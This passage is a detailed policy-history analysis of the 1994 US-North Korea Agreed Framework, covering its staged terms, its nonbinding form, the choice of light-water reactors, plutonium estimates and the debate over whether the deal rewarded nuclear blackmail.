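Some officials now regard the decision not to strike as a mistake. In March 2026 Israel's ambassador to Japan cited it to justify the attack on Iran, arguing that American restraint in 1994 had produced a nuclear-armed North Korea (Financial News, 2026). North Korea did acquire nuclear weapons, but bombing Yongbyon might not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden elsewhere. It might also have started the war that Rhee feared.

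### What each side had to trade

By the summer of 1994, North Korea's most urgent bargaining asset was the spent fuel in its storage pond. Albright thought the reprocessing plant could extract the plutonium in as little as three and a half to five months. The fuel was also corroding, which gave North Korea a safety reason to reprocess it, so Washington could not let the talks drag on. The two unfinished reactors were a longer-term threat. North Korea could also offer access to the waste sites and could still resume its withdrawal from the NPT.

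Washington's threats were weaker than they looked, because sanctions depended on China, which supplied most of North Korea's oil, and force depended on South Korea's willingness to risk an attack on Seoul. Washington had better inducements. It could cancel military exercises, offer security assurances and open diplomatic relations without spending much, but reactors would cost billions of dollars, most of which it would have to raise from South Korea and Japan.

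The Americans could not get everything they wanted, and Fischer thinks they chose to accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already separated and to pay for an end to further separation. They were asking for more than the NPT required, since North Korea could have opened the waste sites, put all its plutonium under safeguards and gone on making more without breaking the treaty. Only the 1991 declaration with South Korea prohibited this, and neither government had put it into practice.

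## The terms of the Agreed Framework and the choice of light-water reactors

The Agreed Framework settled an argument about timing that Kang Sok-ju and Robert Gallucci had begun in July 1993. North Korea wanted to meet its obligations step by step as its new reactors were built, and the United States wanted full compliance first. The *Agreed Framework* (1994), which the two men signed in Geneva on 21 October, mostly follows the North Korean sequence. North Korea had to freeze its plutonium plants within a month, but it could keep inspectors away from the disputed waste sites for years. It did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until the new reactors were complete.

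### What each side owed, and when

The United States agreed to lead a consortium that would supply light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts "by a target date of 2003". Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. In return, North Korea would stay in the NPT, freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle everything it had frozen. The two governments promised to move towards normal political and economic relations, and the United States agreed to give North Korea an assurance against nuclear attack.

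The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls this a "sequentially staged process". The 1994 text covers the later stages only briefly, so the last three rows below follow the more detailed schedule in the December 1995 supply agreement between KEDO and North Korea.

| Stage | United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | President Clinton promises in a letter to arrange the reactors and the oil | Starts the freeze, with one month to complete it |
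| By 21 January 1995 | Start oil deliveries; reduce barriers to trade and investment | Reduces its own barriers |
| Supply contract, planned for April 1995 | Commit themselves to building the reactors | Lets ordinary inspections resume at sites outside the freeze |
| A "significant portion" of the project built | Put up buildings and non-nuclear equipment | Comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement |
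| Key nuclear components due | Deliver them for the first reactor | Starts sending its spent fuel abroad |
| First reactor complete | Stop the oil | Has shipped out all the spent fuel; starts dismantling |
| Second reactor complete, target 2003 | Have met their main obligation | Finishes dismantling |

Only the first three stages have firm dates or deadlines. After that, North Korea's duties depend on the progress of construction, so delays to the reactors would also delay inspections. The American negotiators wanted this link. One of them, Gary Samore, said North Korea would have a reason to comply because the project would otherwise stop. Christopher Lawrence, a Georgetown University scholar, interviewed Samore and other negotiators for *Normalization by Other Means* (2020).

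American law also affected the schedule. It prohibited delivering nuclear components to a country not in good standing with the IAEA, but North Korea refused to open the waste sites until it had seen substantial progress on the reactors. The delegation asked experts in Washington what percentage of a reactor could be built without nuclear parts. The negotiators called the result the "percent solution".

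At a White House briefing three days before the signing, Gallucci defended the delay in special inspections, which he estimated were about five years away (American Presidency Project, *Press Briefing by Ambassador Robert Gallucci*, 1994). He said that keeping the small reactor shut, keeping the spent fuel in its pond and stopping construction of the larger reactors could not wait. But the waste sites "aren't going anywhere", he said, and inspectors could analyse them just as well in five years. This is a good argument about priorities, but it assumes that North Korea would not tamper with the sites in the meantime, and North Korea had already covered one of them with earth and landscaping.

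The text commits North Korea to take "all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA" to verify its initial report of 1992. It never mentions special inspections, a term Gallucci had promised Kang he would not use again. Gallucci told reporters that the "all steps" wording covered the waste sites, but Niksch (2001) notes in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* that North Korea's own descriptions of its obligations left out special inspections.

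Other promises were equally open to dispute. The two countries would open liaison offices once they had settled "technical issues", and exchange ambassadors as they made progress "on issues of concern to each side", which the text does not name. According to Niksch, Gallucci later said that full relations would depend on North Korea's missile programme and its forces along the demilitarised zone, neither of which appears in the agreement.

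The security assurance covered only "the threat or use of nuclear weapons by the U.S.", whereas the joint statement of June 1993 had covered force in general, although the preamble reaffirms the principles of that statement. According to American officials' talking points, the assurance would apply only while North Korea remained an NPT member in good standing, but the text contains no such condition.

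The Agreed Framework covers uranium enrichment only indirectly. In it, North Korea promised to "consistently take steps" to implement its 1991 declaration with South Korea, which bans enrichment plants. Niksch reports that American officials also spoke of a confidential minute forbidding new nuclear facilities elsewhere in the country. North Korea has not acknowledged that the minute exists.

### Why it was not a treaty

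In the sentence that introduces the terms, the two governments "decided to take the following actions". The State Department chose "decided" with care, because American lawyers use that word in political documents and "agreed" in binding ones. Gallucci told Lawrence that his delegation's lawyer had described the document as a framework for action rather than an agreement: "We do stuff, they do stuff." The text also has no clauses on amendment, disputes or entry into force.

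*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, gives the official reason for the agreement's nonbinding form. State Department officials said that it was not in the U.S. interest to accept a legal duty to provide reactors and oil. They wanted to be free to respond to North Korea's actions.

The choice also avoided a Senate vote, in which a treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority and could have been rejected or given conditions. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the executive branch must send even ordinary executive agreements to Congress for information. The State Department decided that the Agreed Framework did not qualify as one, and gave Congress the text informally.

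GAO accepted this decision but found the wording less clear than the State Department claimed. The passage on oil, for example, reads like a firm promise, with a starting date and an annual quantity. GAO was more persuaded by the two governments' later reference, in June 1995, to their "political commitments" under the framework. The United States, South Korea and Japan had by then set up KEDO through a binding agreement, and KEDO's supply agreement with North Korea was also binding. Most of the promises on reactors and oil therefore became legal obligations of KEDO, and Congress had voted on none of them. GAO warned that such arrangements can pressure Congress to pay for commitments it had little part in making.

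North Korea had asked for a firmer commitment from the president himself. The day before the signing, Clinton wrote to Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father, and promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil (Clinton 1994, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). If either failed to arrive for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would use those powers to provide it from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Despite its strong language, the letter was not legally binding, and Clinton could not promise money that only Congress could grant.

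A treaty would not necessarily have protected North Korea much better. As GAO points out, Congress can refuse to fund even a binding international commitment. But a Senate vote would have shown early whether the deal had enough support to last.

### What the oil replaced

The agreement says that the oil will "offset the energy foregone due to the freeze". The amount fits this description if all three of North Korea's graphite-moderated reactors count as working power stations.

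A ton of heavy fuel oil contains about 40 gigajoules of heat, and an oil-fired power station turns roughly a third of that into electricity. One terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours, equals 3.6 million gigajoules. So the oil could generate:

500,000 tons × 40 gigajoules × 0.33 ÷ 3.6 million = about 1.8 TWh a year

The three reactors had electrical ratings of 5, 50 and 200 megawatts, or 255 in all. A year has 8,760 hours. If the reactors had run 80 per cent of the time, they would have generated:

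255 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 1.79 million megawatt-hours, or about 1.8 TWh a year

The match is close enough to suggest that negotiators calculated the quantity this way, or at least could defend it this way. The quantity was generous to North Korea. Albright expected the small reactor to run about 80 per cent of the time at best, and at 60 per cent, the historical average for commercial reactors of this type, the three reactors would have produced only 1.3 TWh.

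Two of the three reactors were still unfinished. The 5-megawatt reactor alone would have generated 0.035 TWh, which North Korea could have replaced with about 10,000 tons of oil. The other 490,000 tons compensated for electricity from the two unfinished plants. GAO says these were due to be completed in the mid-1990s, and NTI's *Taecheon 200MWe Nuclear Reactor* gives 1996 for the larger one. But both GAO and Niksch cite reports that the reactors had no power lines, so it is not clear how much electricity North Korea would have got from them.

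Washington had a reason to accept these terms. A US government fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996) presents the energy supplied to North Korea as making up for a shortfall caused by its decision to give up its own programme. The more seriously Washington took the reactors as a source of electricity, the more the oil looked like compensation rather than a payment for good behaviour.

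An extra 1.8 TWh would have eased North Korea's power shortage but not ended it. The Nautilus Institute's *Laying the Foundations of Energy Security for the DPRK* (2021) puts the country's generation between 2000 and 2020 at 13 to 18 TWh a year, so the oil could have generated 10 to 14 per cent as much electricity. In practice it would have generated less. According to the American talking points, the oil was for "a specific power plant", but Niksch says that North Korea had only one oil-fired plant, which could not burn 500,000 tons a year.

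### Why not coal?

At the same 80 per cent of capacity, the light-water reactors would have generated much more electricity, 14 TWh a year, roughly doubling the country's supply. But both governments knew that conventional power stations could have produced the same electricity sooner and for less money.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor was also badly suited to North Korea's grid. Engineers generally keep each generating unit below about a tenth of a grid's capacity, so that the grid can keep running if the unit stops. The Nautilus Institute puts the North Korean grid's nominal capacity at 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts, which comes close to meeting this rule, but much of the equipment was in poor repair. Generation of 13 to 18 TWh a year is an average of only 1,500 to 2,050 megawatts. One of the new reactors at full power would have produced half to two-thirds as much as all the country's other power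 plants combined, and a sudden shutdown could have blacked out much of the country.

GAO reported that modernising the grid could cost up to $750 million, on top of more than $4 billion for the reactors. KEDO repeatedly refused North Korea's requests to pay for the grid work. Coal plants could have been smaller, and North Korea has billions of tonnes of coal. The Nautilus Institute had warned in 1993 that nuclear power would probably make poor economic sense there.

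Gary Milhollin, a non-proliferation expert, told a Senate hearing in January 1995 that "nobody outside the country seems to know" why North Korea wanted light-water reactors. The agreement's supporters conceded that conventional power plants would have been better, but said North Korea would not have accepted them.

### Reactors as a commitment

Lawrence thinks this debate misunderstood what the reactors were for. He argues that they were chosen because they were expensive, slow and complex, which would tie the two countries together for decades. If they were a reward, North Korea should have wanted electricity as fast as possible, and the United States should have wanted to provide it as cheaply as possible.

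He argues that a deal would leave North Korea in a weak position, because its plutonium plants were the main reason Washington was talking to it. Once they were gone, the United States would have little reason to keep any promise about diplomatic relations or security, and North Korea knew this. It therefore needed the United States to do something expensive and hard to undo while the plants still existed. A coal-fired power station would not have met this need, because a supplier could build one quickly and leave.

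With light-water reactors, by contrast, North Korea would have had to keep working with foreign suppliers, trainers and safety experts for as long as the reactors ran. About 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, which takes decades to pay for itself, so whoever finances it has a stake in its continued operation. Only a few countries can supply enriched fuel on a commercial scale. Operators also need access to international insurance, and they rely on experience from similar reactors around the world to manage the fuel and prevent accidents.

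This dependence would also have let other countries cut off the fuel if North Korea went back to making bombs, shutting down plants that ran a large part of its industry. So in Lawrence's account the reactors committed both sides, because the suppliers had invested money in North Korea, and North Korea had made its electricity depend on good relations with them.

The staged schedule was meant to build up these commitments gradually. Either side could stop at any point, but the money already spent at the site would be lost, and North Korea's idle graphite reactors would decay further each year. The inadequate grid was also useful, because North Korea would have needed loans from international institutions to modernise it, which would have required changes in American law and opened its finances to outsiders. Lawrence's *A Theory of Engagement with North Korea* (2019) treats the features that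 made the reactors a a poor reward as advantages in a commitment.

Lawrence's theory would also explain why North Korea was stubborn about who built the reactors. A country that wanted only electricity would not care, but North Korea held out for American reactors and American money. Clinton's negotiators knew that Congress would not pay, and persuaded South Korea and Japan to bear most of the cost. That left the United States with little to lose if the project failed. It also raised the possibility that South Korea was investing in a country it expected to take over. North Korea settled for a consortium under American leadership, with what the negotiators called an "American face". The supply agreement even described the South Korean reactor model as an advanced version of a design of US origin.

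Several negotiators told Lawrence much the same thing. Gallucci said that North Korea wanted the Americans "on the hook", and that the project would have meant "the United States was hardwired in". Thomas Fingar, another former American official, said they had not thought of the reactors as a carrot. In 2006, North Korea's foreign ministry called light-water reactors "a physical guarantee" of confidence-building.

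Most of this evidence comes from long after the event. Lawrence conducted his interviews between 2016 and 2019, when the negotiators had an interest in showing that a much-criticised deal had a deeper logic. By 2006, North Korea was using the lost reactors as a grievance. A State Department report of 5 August 1994 is more convincing because it was written during the talks. It says North Korea attached "central importance" to the reactors "as an indication of US good faith".

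Two of the negotiators disagreed. Mitchell Reiss said the North Koreans "didn't want anything else" and called the light-water reactors their "shiny new toy". When Lawrence asked Samore why the North Koreans had insisted on them, Samore replied, "God knows"; they had told him something like "Kim Il-sung said so".

Lawrence answers that both men led negotiations only after the choice was settled, so they never had to think about the reasons for it. He adds that they too described how the reactors would give outsiders influence over North Korea. This is true, but it concerns what the Americans hoped to gain and does not show that North Korea chose the reactors to bind the United States.

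### Prestige, precedent and convenience

The main difficulty for Lawrence's theory is that North Korea had wanted nuclear power stations since 1967. It asked the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia for them decades before it had plutonium to trade or any prospect of normal relations with Washington, so it did not make those early requests to constrain the United States.

In Geneva, North Korea seems to have asked the Americans largely for what the Soviet Union had not delivered under a 1985 agreement. That agreement was also for light-water reactors. Soviet engineers had surveyed the area around Sinpo where KEDO later planned to build, and by 1991 the planned capacity was almost the same as in the Agreed Framework.

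North Korea could also have learned from Moscow's failure the lesson that Lawrence's theory requires. The Soviets had spent no more than a few million dollars on the project when they gave it up, so abandoning it cost them almost nothing. North Korea then had good reason to want its next supplier to pour concrete before North Korea gave up its own plants. That may be why North Korea, which wanted reactors because of the Soviet precedent, also cared so much about the order of events.

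Prestige would explain why North Korea preferred nuclear power to coal, especially as South Korea already had a large nuclear industry. It would also explain more simply why North Korea refused South Korean reactors, since accepting them would have been humiliating. Lawrence replies that North Korea presented the issue as one of trust. In March 1995 its foreign ministry said that naming a South Korean model amounted to declaring that the United States would break the agreement. But a government that felt humiliated was unlikely to say so in public, and North Korea could have had both concerns.

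Convenience is a good explanation for why the United States agreed to light-water reactors. North Korea had proposed them in 1993, and Washington had already said in writing that it was prepared to support the idea. South Korea was building a suitable model at home and could pay for more. Replacing old reactors with new ones also let North Korea claim that it was modernising its nuclear industry rather than surrendering it. Lawrence found no discussion of conventional power plants in 178 American documents from the sixteen months of talks, although another history records a brief attempt in August 1994 to interest the North Koreans in them. The lack of discussion suggests that the Americans accepted the North's demand without much thought about alternatives.

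Niksch cites reports that in 2000 the Clinton administration considered replacing one of the light-water reactors with a conventional power station. If American officials had valued the reactors mainly for the long relationship they would create, they would probably have been more reluctant to give one up.

Lawrence is more persuasive on why North Korea fought over the timing and the American role than on why it wanted reactors in the first place. KEDO was to finance the reactors through an interest-free loan, which gave its lenders a reason to want North Korea to run them successfully and repay the money. But the lenders were mainly South Korea and Japan, and North Korea's doubts were about the United States. Lawrence regards this problem with the commitment as the deal's fatal weakness. The administration told Congress that the United States would contribute no more than about $30 million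 a year to KEDO. This reassured senators, but it also showed North Korea how little Washington had at stake.

He also argues that a government determined to have nuclear weapons would never have offered to trade its plutonium plants for reactors it could not run alone. The offer would be stronger evidence if North Korea had proposed to give up the plants at the start. Under the schedule, it kept the plants, the spent fuel and any plutonium it had already separated until the new reactors were well advanced. It sacrificed years of production and let its two large reactors decay, but an undecided government could have accepted those terms as easily as one that had decided to disarm.

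### Plutonium from the new reactors

Critics of the deal objected that light-water reactors also produce plutonium. According to Niksch, non-government experts claimed that North Korea could use the first supply of fuel to produce enough plutonium for up to 70 bombs a year before the United States could cut off further deliveries. Gallucci acknowledged that this was "a technical possibility".

Comparing the reactors' plutonium output in kilograms is safer than comparing it in bombs, because estimates of how much plutonium a bomb needs varied widely. In January 1994 the US Department of Energy cut its figure from 8 kilograms to 4. GAO calculated that the two unfinished graphite reactors could make 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs, while Gallucci estimated that the same amount would make nearly 30. The Nautilus Institute's figures for the light-water reactors imply about 500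 kilograms a year, roughly twice what all three graphite reactors could have made.

The critics were therefore right about the quantity of plutonium, but North Korea would have found it much harder to use. Fuel normally stays in a light-water reactor so long that its plutonium is poorly suited to weapons. According to the State Department, such plutonium is more dangerous to handle and makes the power of a bomb harder to predict. North Korea could have got better material by removing the fuel early, but it would then have got less plutonium from each load and used up imported fuel faster.

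North Korea could not have secretly removed fuel from the light-water reactors to extract plutonium. Operators have to shut down a light-water reactor to unload it, and satellites can detect the shutdown. The fuel also comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. After the fuel had cooled, North Korea would have had to reprocess it. The plant at Yongbyon handled the metal fuel of the graphite reactors. Light-water fuel is a ceramic in tubes usually made of zirconium alloy, so the plant would have needed new equipment to cut it up and dissolve it. The agreement also required North Korea to dismantle that plant.

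Dismantling was to start only when the first new reactor was complete and to finish when the second was. For a time, North Korea could therefore have had both a working light-water reactor and at least part of its reprocessing plant. Hans Blix and others also suspected that it might have a small, hidden reprocessing plant.

If North Korea had used the reactor fuel to make bombs, the obvious response would have been to stop supplying more. American officials counted on this, and the Department of Energy barred US companies from passing on technology that would help North Korea make its own fuel. But Niksch points out that a cut-off would work only if other possible suppliers, such as Russia and China, joined in. It also would not recover fuel already in the country. North Korea would have had to weigh a large stock of poor-quality plutonium against losing about half its electricity.

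For the United States, the exchange meant more plutonium in North Korea, but in a form that would take longer to use and give more warning. This was better than letting the graphite reactors go ahead but worse than providing coal-fired power stations, which make no plutonium. Light-water reactors also gave North Korea a civilian reason to want enriched uranium. When it later built a small light-water reactor of its own, it said its enrichment plant at Yongbyon was there to supply the fuel.

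## Did the agreement reward nuclear blackmail?

President Clinton called the Agreed Framework "good for the safety of the entire world" in remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine (1994) reprinted. Many Republicans thought he had given in to blackmail. Their party won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and by the end of January 1995 four Senate committees had held hearings on the deal.

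### The reception in Washington and Seoul

Before there was a deal, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was already complaining of "appeasement" and of blackmail by "a minor power" in *Clinton's Retreat on North Korea Invites Agression*. The Congressional Record (1994) lists an amendment by Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, to withhold funds from North Korea until the president certified that it had no nuclear weapons.

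Two weeks after the signing, Plunk (1994), in *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, called the terms "front loaded" in North Korea's favour. In January Milhollin (1995), in *Messages Behind the US-North Korean Nuclear Accord*, told the Senate Energy Committee that a country could now join the NPT, secretly make bombs and collect billions of dollars' worth of free energy. (KEDO was actually to supply the reactors on an interest-free loan.) Six days later Wolfowitz (1995), a former Pentagon official, told the Foreign Relations Committee in *The North Korean Nuclear Deal and East Asian Security* that giving way to pressure would bring more of it. Senator Frank Murkowski, who had just visited Pyongyang, said in the Congressional Record (1995) that the agreement carried "a scent of appeasement".

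South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, was also unhappy. Two weeks before the signing he told the *New York Times* that his country had talked to the North more than 400 times and that "It didn't get us anywhere". James Laney, the US ambassador in Seoul, thought the real grievance was that South Koreans had no seat at the talks. In a statement that Senator Paul Simon entered in the Congressional Record (1995), Laney said opinion in Seoul had since moved in favour of the deal, and that the stock market had risen more than 20 per cent since negotiations resumed. Investors were probably relieved to have avoided a war, so the rise is weak evidence about whether Washington conceded too much.

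Few of these critics wanted to cancel the agreement. Wolfowitz said that doing so would split the United States from its allies and give North Korea a pretext to restart its programme. Murkowski thought the United States was bound by what its president had signed, but said "all bets are off" if the administration asked Congress for the money. By May 1995, Plunk (1995) was writing in *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* that North Korea had kept the freeze and that the administration's efforts deserved support.

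Critics used the word "blackmail" for three different complaints. They said that the United States was paying North Korea to meet obligations it already had, that North Korea would learn to provoke for payment, and that other governments would learn to start nuclear programmes. Some of these complaints were stronger than others.

### Paying for old promises

Milhollin pointed out that Washington had never before treated a country as a treaty member in good standing while it was openly breaching its inspection duties. He quoted Hans Blix of the IAEA, who had said that members had to accept all inspections and could not choose among them "a la carte".

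Laney answered, in a second memo that Simon submitted, that the United States had used the reactors and the oil to get North Korea to go further than the NPT required, and had refused to offer the reactors as a reward for late compliance with the treaty. Comparing the 1994 promises with North Korea's earlier ones shows that he was about half right.

| North Korea's promise in 1994 | Had it already promised this? |
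|---|---|
| Stay in the NPT | No. Article X let it leave with three months' notice |
| Let the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration | Yes, in its safeguards agreement |
| Not reprocess the spent fuel, and dismantle the reprocessing plant | Yes, in the 1991 declaration with South Korea, though not under the NPT |
| Shut down its working reactor, stop building two more and dismantle all three | No |

The reactors mattered most to Washington because the two unfinished ones would have produced nearly all the plutonium. The United States therefore got something new from the agreement, but it also agreed to start providing benefits about five years before North Korea had to allow inspections it already owed.

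Laney's defence is also weaker if the reactors were meant for bombs, since the NPT already prohibited North Korea from making them. Wolfowitz listed "legitimizing the pretense" that the programme was for energy as one of the deal's drawbacks. American negotiators may have had to go along with the pretence, because North Korea was never going to accept payment for ending a bomb programme it said it did not have.

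### North Korea's behaviour before and after 1994

North Korea had made threats before the Agreed Framework, but if any episode taught it that threats work, it was the 1993–94 crisis. In 1975–77 it had threatened the Soviet Union and others, and got attention but no reactor. In 1993–94 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT and unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods, and it ended up with a promise of two reactors and years of free oil.

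Wolfowitz predicted that North Korea would keep threatening to restart the frozen plants in order to extract more. Niksch describes several later disputes that can be checked against this:

- In April 1995 North Korea refused to accept South Korean reactors, and the talks broke down. The United States and South Korea held firm, and in June North Korea agreed to negotiate with KEDO.
- In April 1996, according to a Japanese newspaper, a North Korean official told American diplomats that South Korea and Japan would face four nuclear missiles if they did not send food.
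- In May 1998 North Korea stopped packing its spent fuel into storage containers because the oil was arriving late. It agreed to resume that August.
- In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans visit Kumchangri, an underground site that US intelligence suspected of being nuclear, in return for at least 500,000 tons of food. The first visitors found no sign of nuclear activity, though there had been reports that North Korea had removed equipment.
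- In 1999 and 2000 it asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles. Washington refused, but in September 1999 it agreed to lift major sanctions in return for a pause in missile tests.

The 1998 dispute is hard to call extortion, because North Korea was complaining about late delivery of something the United States had promised. Kumchangri and the missile tests fit the critics' prediction much better. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket in August 1998, and a year later it got relief from sanctions for agreeing not to fire another. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker warned that such "tit-for-tat" rewards encourage a country like North Korea "to turn to blackmail".

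So North Korea kept selling restraint, but mostly on subjects the 1994 agreement had left out. It kept its plutonium plants shut throughout these disputes. It is unclear how much of this behaviour the agreement caused, since a government facing famine, with no Soviet credit and little to export except missiles, would have looked for things to sell anyway.

### When it pays to start a programme

The complaint about other countries is an argument about moral hazard, the risk that paying to stop a behaviour encourages more of it. Suppose a nuclear programme costs 1 unit, a buy-out pays 3, and the government in question has no use for a bomb. If the chance of a buy-out is p, the government can expect to gain:

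3p − 1

This is positive when p is greater than one third. In general, starting a programme is worthwhile when the chance of a buy-out exceeds the programme's cost divided by the payment.

If a government that nobody buys off loses another 2 units to sanctions or an attack, the expected gain falls to 3p − 1 − 2(1 − p), and the threshold for the chance of a buy-out rises to 60 per cent. If the government also expects to receive only half of what the buyer promises, the threshold rises to 86 per cent.

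The example also assumes that the buyer cannot tell a government that wants a bomb from one that is bluffing. Inspections may not help much with this problem. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a formal model in which states can arm secretly with one in which inspectors can verify what they do. Inspections usually made peace and non-proliferation more likely, but any gains a state could extort by keeping others guessing were also available under inspection.

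### When a buy-out holds

Most formal work on nonproliferation deals is instead about governments that would gain from having a bomb. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, asks why such a government would not take the payment and build the bomb anyway. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end, and one of them can pay to become stronger.

In an invented example, two states divide something worth 10 a year. The weaker one gets 4 without a bomb and would get 6 with one, but the bomb costs the equivalent of 1 a year. Building it would leave the weaker state with 5, so it will accept any offer above 5 not to build. Its rival would have to concede 6 to an armed opponent, so it gains from any deal below 6. At 5.5 both are better off than if the weaker state had built the bomb, because no money is spent on building it.

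Both sides have a reason to keep this bargain as long as the payments come in instalments. The rival keeps paying because the weaker state would otherwise start building, and the weaker state holds off because building would leave it with 5, after paying for the bomb, instead of 5.5. When bombs are expensive enough, no payment is needed. At a cost of 3 a year, building would leave the weaker state with 3, less than it already has.

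Deals to buy nuclear restraint can fail if a bomb would shift the balance of power so far that the rival would rather attack than pay, according to *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. They can also fail if the weaker state expects to lose its ability to build a bomb. According to Spaniel's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the rival would stop paying once the weaker state could no longer build one, and the weaker state can foresee this.

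Wolfowitz objected that North Korea would keep the ability to restart its plants and would use it to demand more. In Spaniel's model, that ability keeps the other side making concessions. The oil deliveries fit the model well, since they were made regularly in exchange for a freeze that North Korea could end at any time. But North Korea was supposed to dismantle the plants that gave it leverage, so the later stages fit badly. In Lawrence's account, the new reactors were meant to make up for this weakness.

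The political scientists Bas and Coe come closer to supporting the critics. In their theory, a deal is possible only if the alternative is damaging conflict. It is most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when others think it is close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions alone, but it has to be more generous, so a government that expects the late offer will refuse the early one. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals and found support for them.

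Suppose, in the units used earlier, that a government can take 1 now or spend 1 more on its programme in the hope of being offered 3 later. Holding out is the better choice if the chance of getting the later offer is greater than two thirds.

In 1991–92 North Korea received mainly reassurance, such as the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from the South. By the summer of 1994 the spent fuel in its cooling pond contained enough plutonium for several bombs, the United States was preparing for war, and the offer soon grew to include reactors and oil. A government watching from outside could reasonably have concluded that it is better to settle late. However, the sequence does not show that North Korea held out on purpose, and nobody had offered it reactors in 1992.

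### Iraq, Iran and Libya

The best evidence that another government noticed what North Korea received comes from Iraq. Its foreign minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahhaf, complained to Rolf Ekeus, who ran the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, that North Korea was getting a $4 billion reactor and unlimited oil for refusing inspections. "What do we get?" he asked. "We get nothing." Ekeus described the exchange to the *Washington Post*, and a Senate statement of 5 January 1995 in the Congressional Record repeated it.

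But Iraq already had UN inspectors looking for its weapons, so Sahhaf's remark cannot show that the payment led Iraq to start a programme. He had noticed that two countries could defy inspectors and only one of them would be paid, which shows why a government might hesitate to copy North Korea.

The critics worried most about Iran. Plunk thought it might now try to get benefits first, in exchange for promises of later concessions. Milhollin expected it to demand the same exemption from special inspections. Neither could point to anything Iran had done because of the agreement, and Milhollin's own testimony suggests that Iran was not following North Korea's example. He said the CIA believed Iran was already running a secret bomb programme, but a government that wants benefits in return for nuclear restraint has to let other governments find out what it could give up.

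Wolfowitz and Milhollin had better evidence that the agreement hurt American efforts to stop Germany and Russia from supplying light-water reactors to Iran. Washington's position was harder to defend once it was arranging the same type of reactor for North Korea. Russia had just announced that it would finish the two reactors at Bushehr, which German companies had begun. Wolfowitz said the agreement was "already creating difficulties" for the American efforts. Giving North Korea coal-fired power stations instead of reactors would have avoided this problem.

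Libya is also on the critics' lists. While North Korea's 200-megawatt reactor was still under construction, the Washington Institute, another think tank, wrote that the lesson about nuclear bargaining power "surely has not been missed" by Iran, Libya and Iraq. This was a guess about what those governments were thinking. The critics had no statement from Libyan or Syrian officials comparable to Sahhaf's.

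The small number of nuclear-armed states does not settle the question either. Duck of Minerva counted nine in 2012, far fewer than the 25 that President Kennedy had feared by the 1970s. But that count would miss governments that started programmes to trade them for concessions, because they would have stopped before building a bomb.

North Korea's deal was probably hard to copy. Laney wrote that the South's "unique willingness" to pay for the reactors meant they set no precedent. South Korea could expect to inherit them one day, and most governments do not have a rich neighbour with that motive. Martin (2002), in *Rewarding North Korea*, also attributes the choice of incentives partly to unusual conditions on the peninsula. And if Bas and Coe are right that deals happen only where the alternative is conflict, an imitator would have to risk war or heavy sanctions before anyone made it an offer,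 which is a much worse bet than the one in the simple example.

### Whether there was a better alternative

Defenders of the agreement said the alternatives were war or unlimited plutonium production. The Arms Control Association argued that punishing North Korea for its past actions by means short of war would not have stopped it from making up to 30 more bombs a year.

The critics rejected this choice. Wolfowitz wanted to increase the economic pressure until North Korea had to choose between ending its confrontation with the South and risking economic ruin. Murkowski thought the country was ready to collapse from within and that Carter's visit had thrown away the chance of sanctions. They had one good piece of evidence. According to Niksch, Kim Il Sung offered Carter the freeze after China reportedly told Kim that it would not veto a first round of sanctions. If so, pressure was already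 having some effect.

Pressure was unlikely to work quickly enough. North Korea could have separated the plutonium in its spent fuel within about five months, and it was due to finish the larger reactors in about two years. Laney reported that experts thought the country could withstand sanctions for some time, especially with Chinese help. The government later survived a famine that killed at least 600,000 people. Wolfowitz, who had warned that the agreement might become "a life-support system", could reply that foreign aid helped it survive. Still, a government that could let so many of its people starve was unlikely to give up its reactors within months because of sanctions.

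### Could North Korea have had 100 weapons by 2003?

The most quoted estimate of what the freeze achieved comes from Thomas Hubbard, a US ambassador to South Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022), he concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. The association does not explain how he got this number, but it can be checked against the capacity of the reactors.

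Milhollin estimated that all three graphite reactors together would make no more than 150 kilograms of plutonium a year. The calculation below assumes that the two larger ones would have started in 1997, that the small one would have restarted in 1995, and that the plutonium would have taken two years to be ready for use. By the end of 2002, North Korea could then have used four years of output from the larger reactors, six from the small one, and the 25 kilograms in the fuel it unloaded in 1994. The annual outputs are those given earlier for the two smaller reactors and Milhollin's total for all three.

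| Reactors running | Plutonium by end of 2002 | Weapons at 5 kg each | Weapons at 8 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 55–65 kg | 11–13 | 7–8 |
| Small and 50-megawatt reactors | 215–277 kg | 43–55 | 27–35 |
| All three | about 635 kg | about 127 | about 80 |

The IAEA used 8 kilograms as its standard, but according to Niksch, its spokesman admitted in 1994 that the agency had long known this was too high. Hubbard's figure is therefore reasonable as an upper estimate, if North Korea had finished both large reactors on time, run them well, reprocessed far more fuel than it ever did, and turned the plutonium into working weapons.

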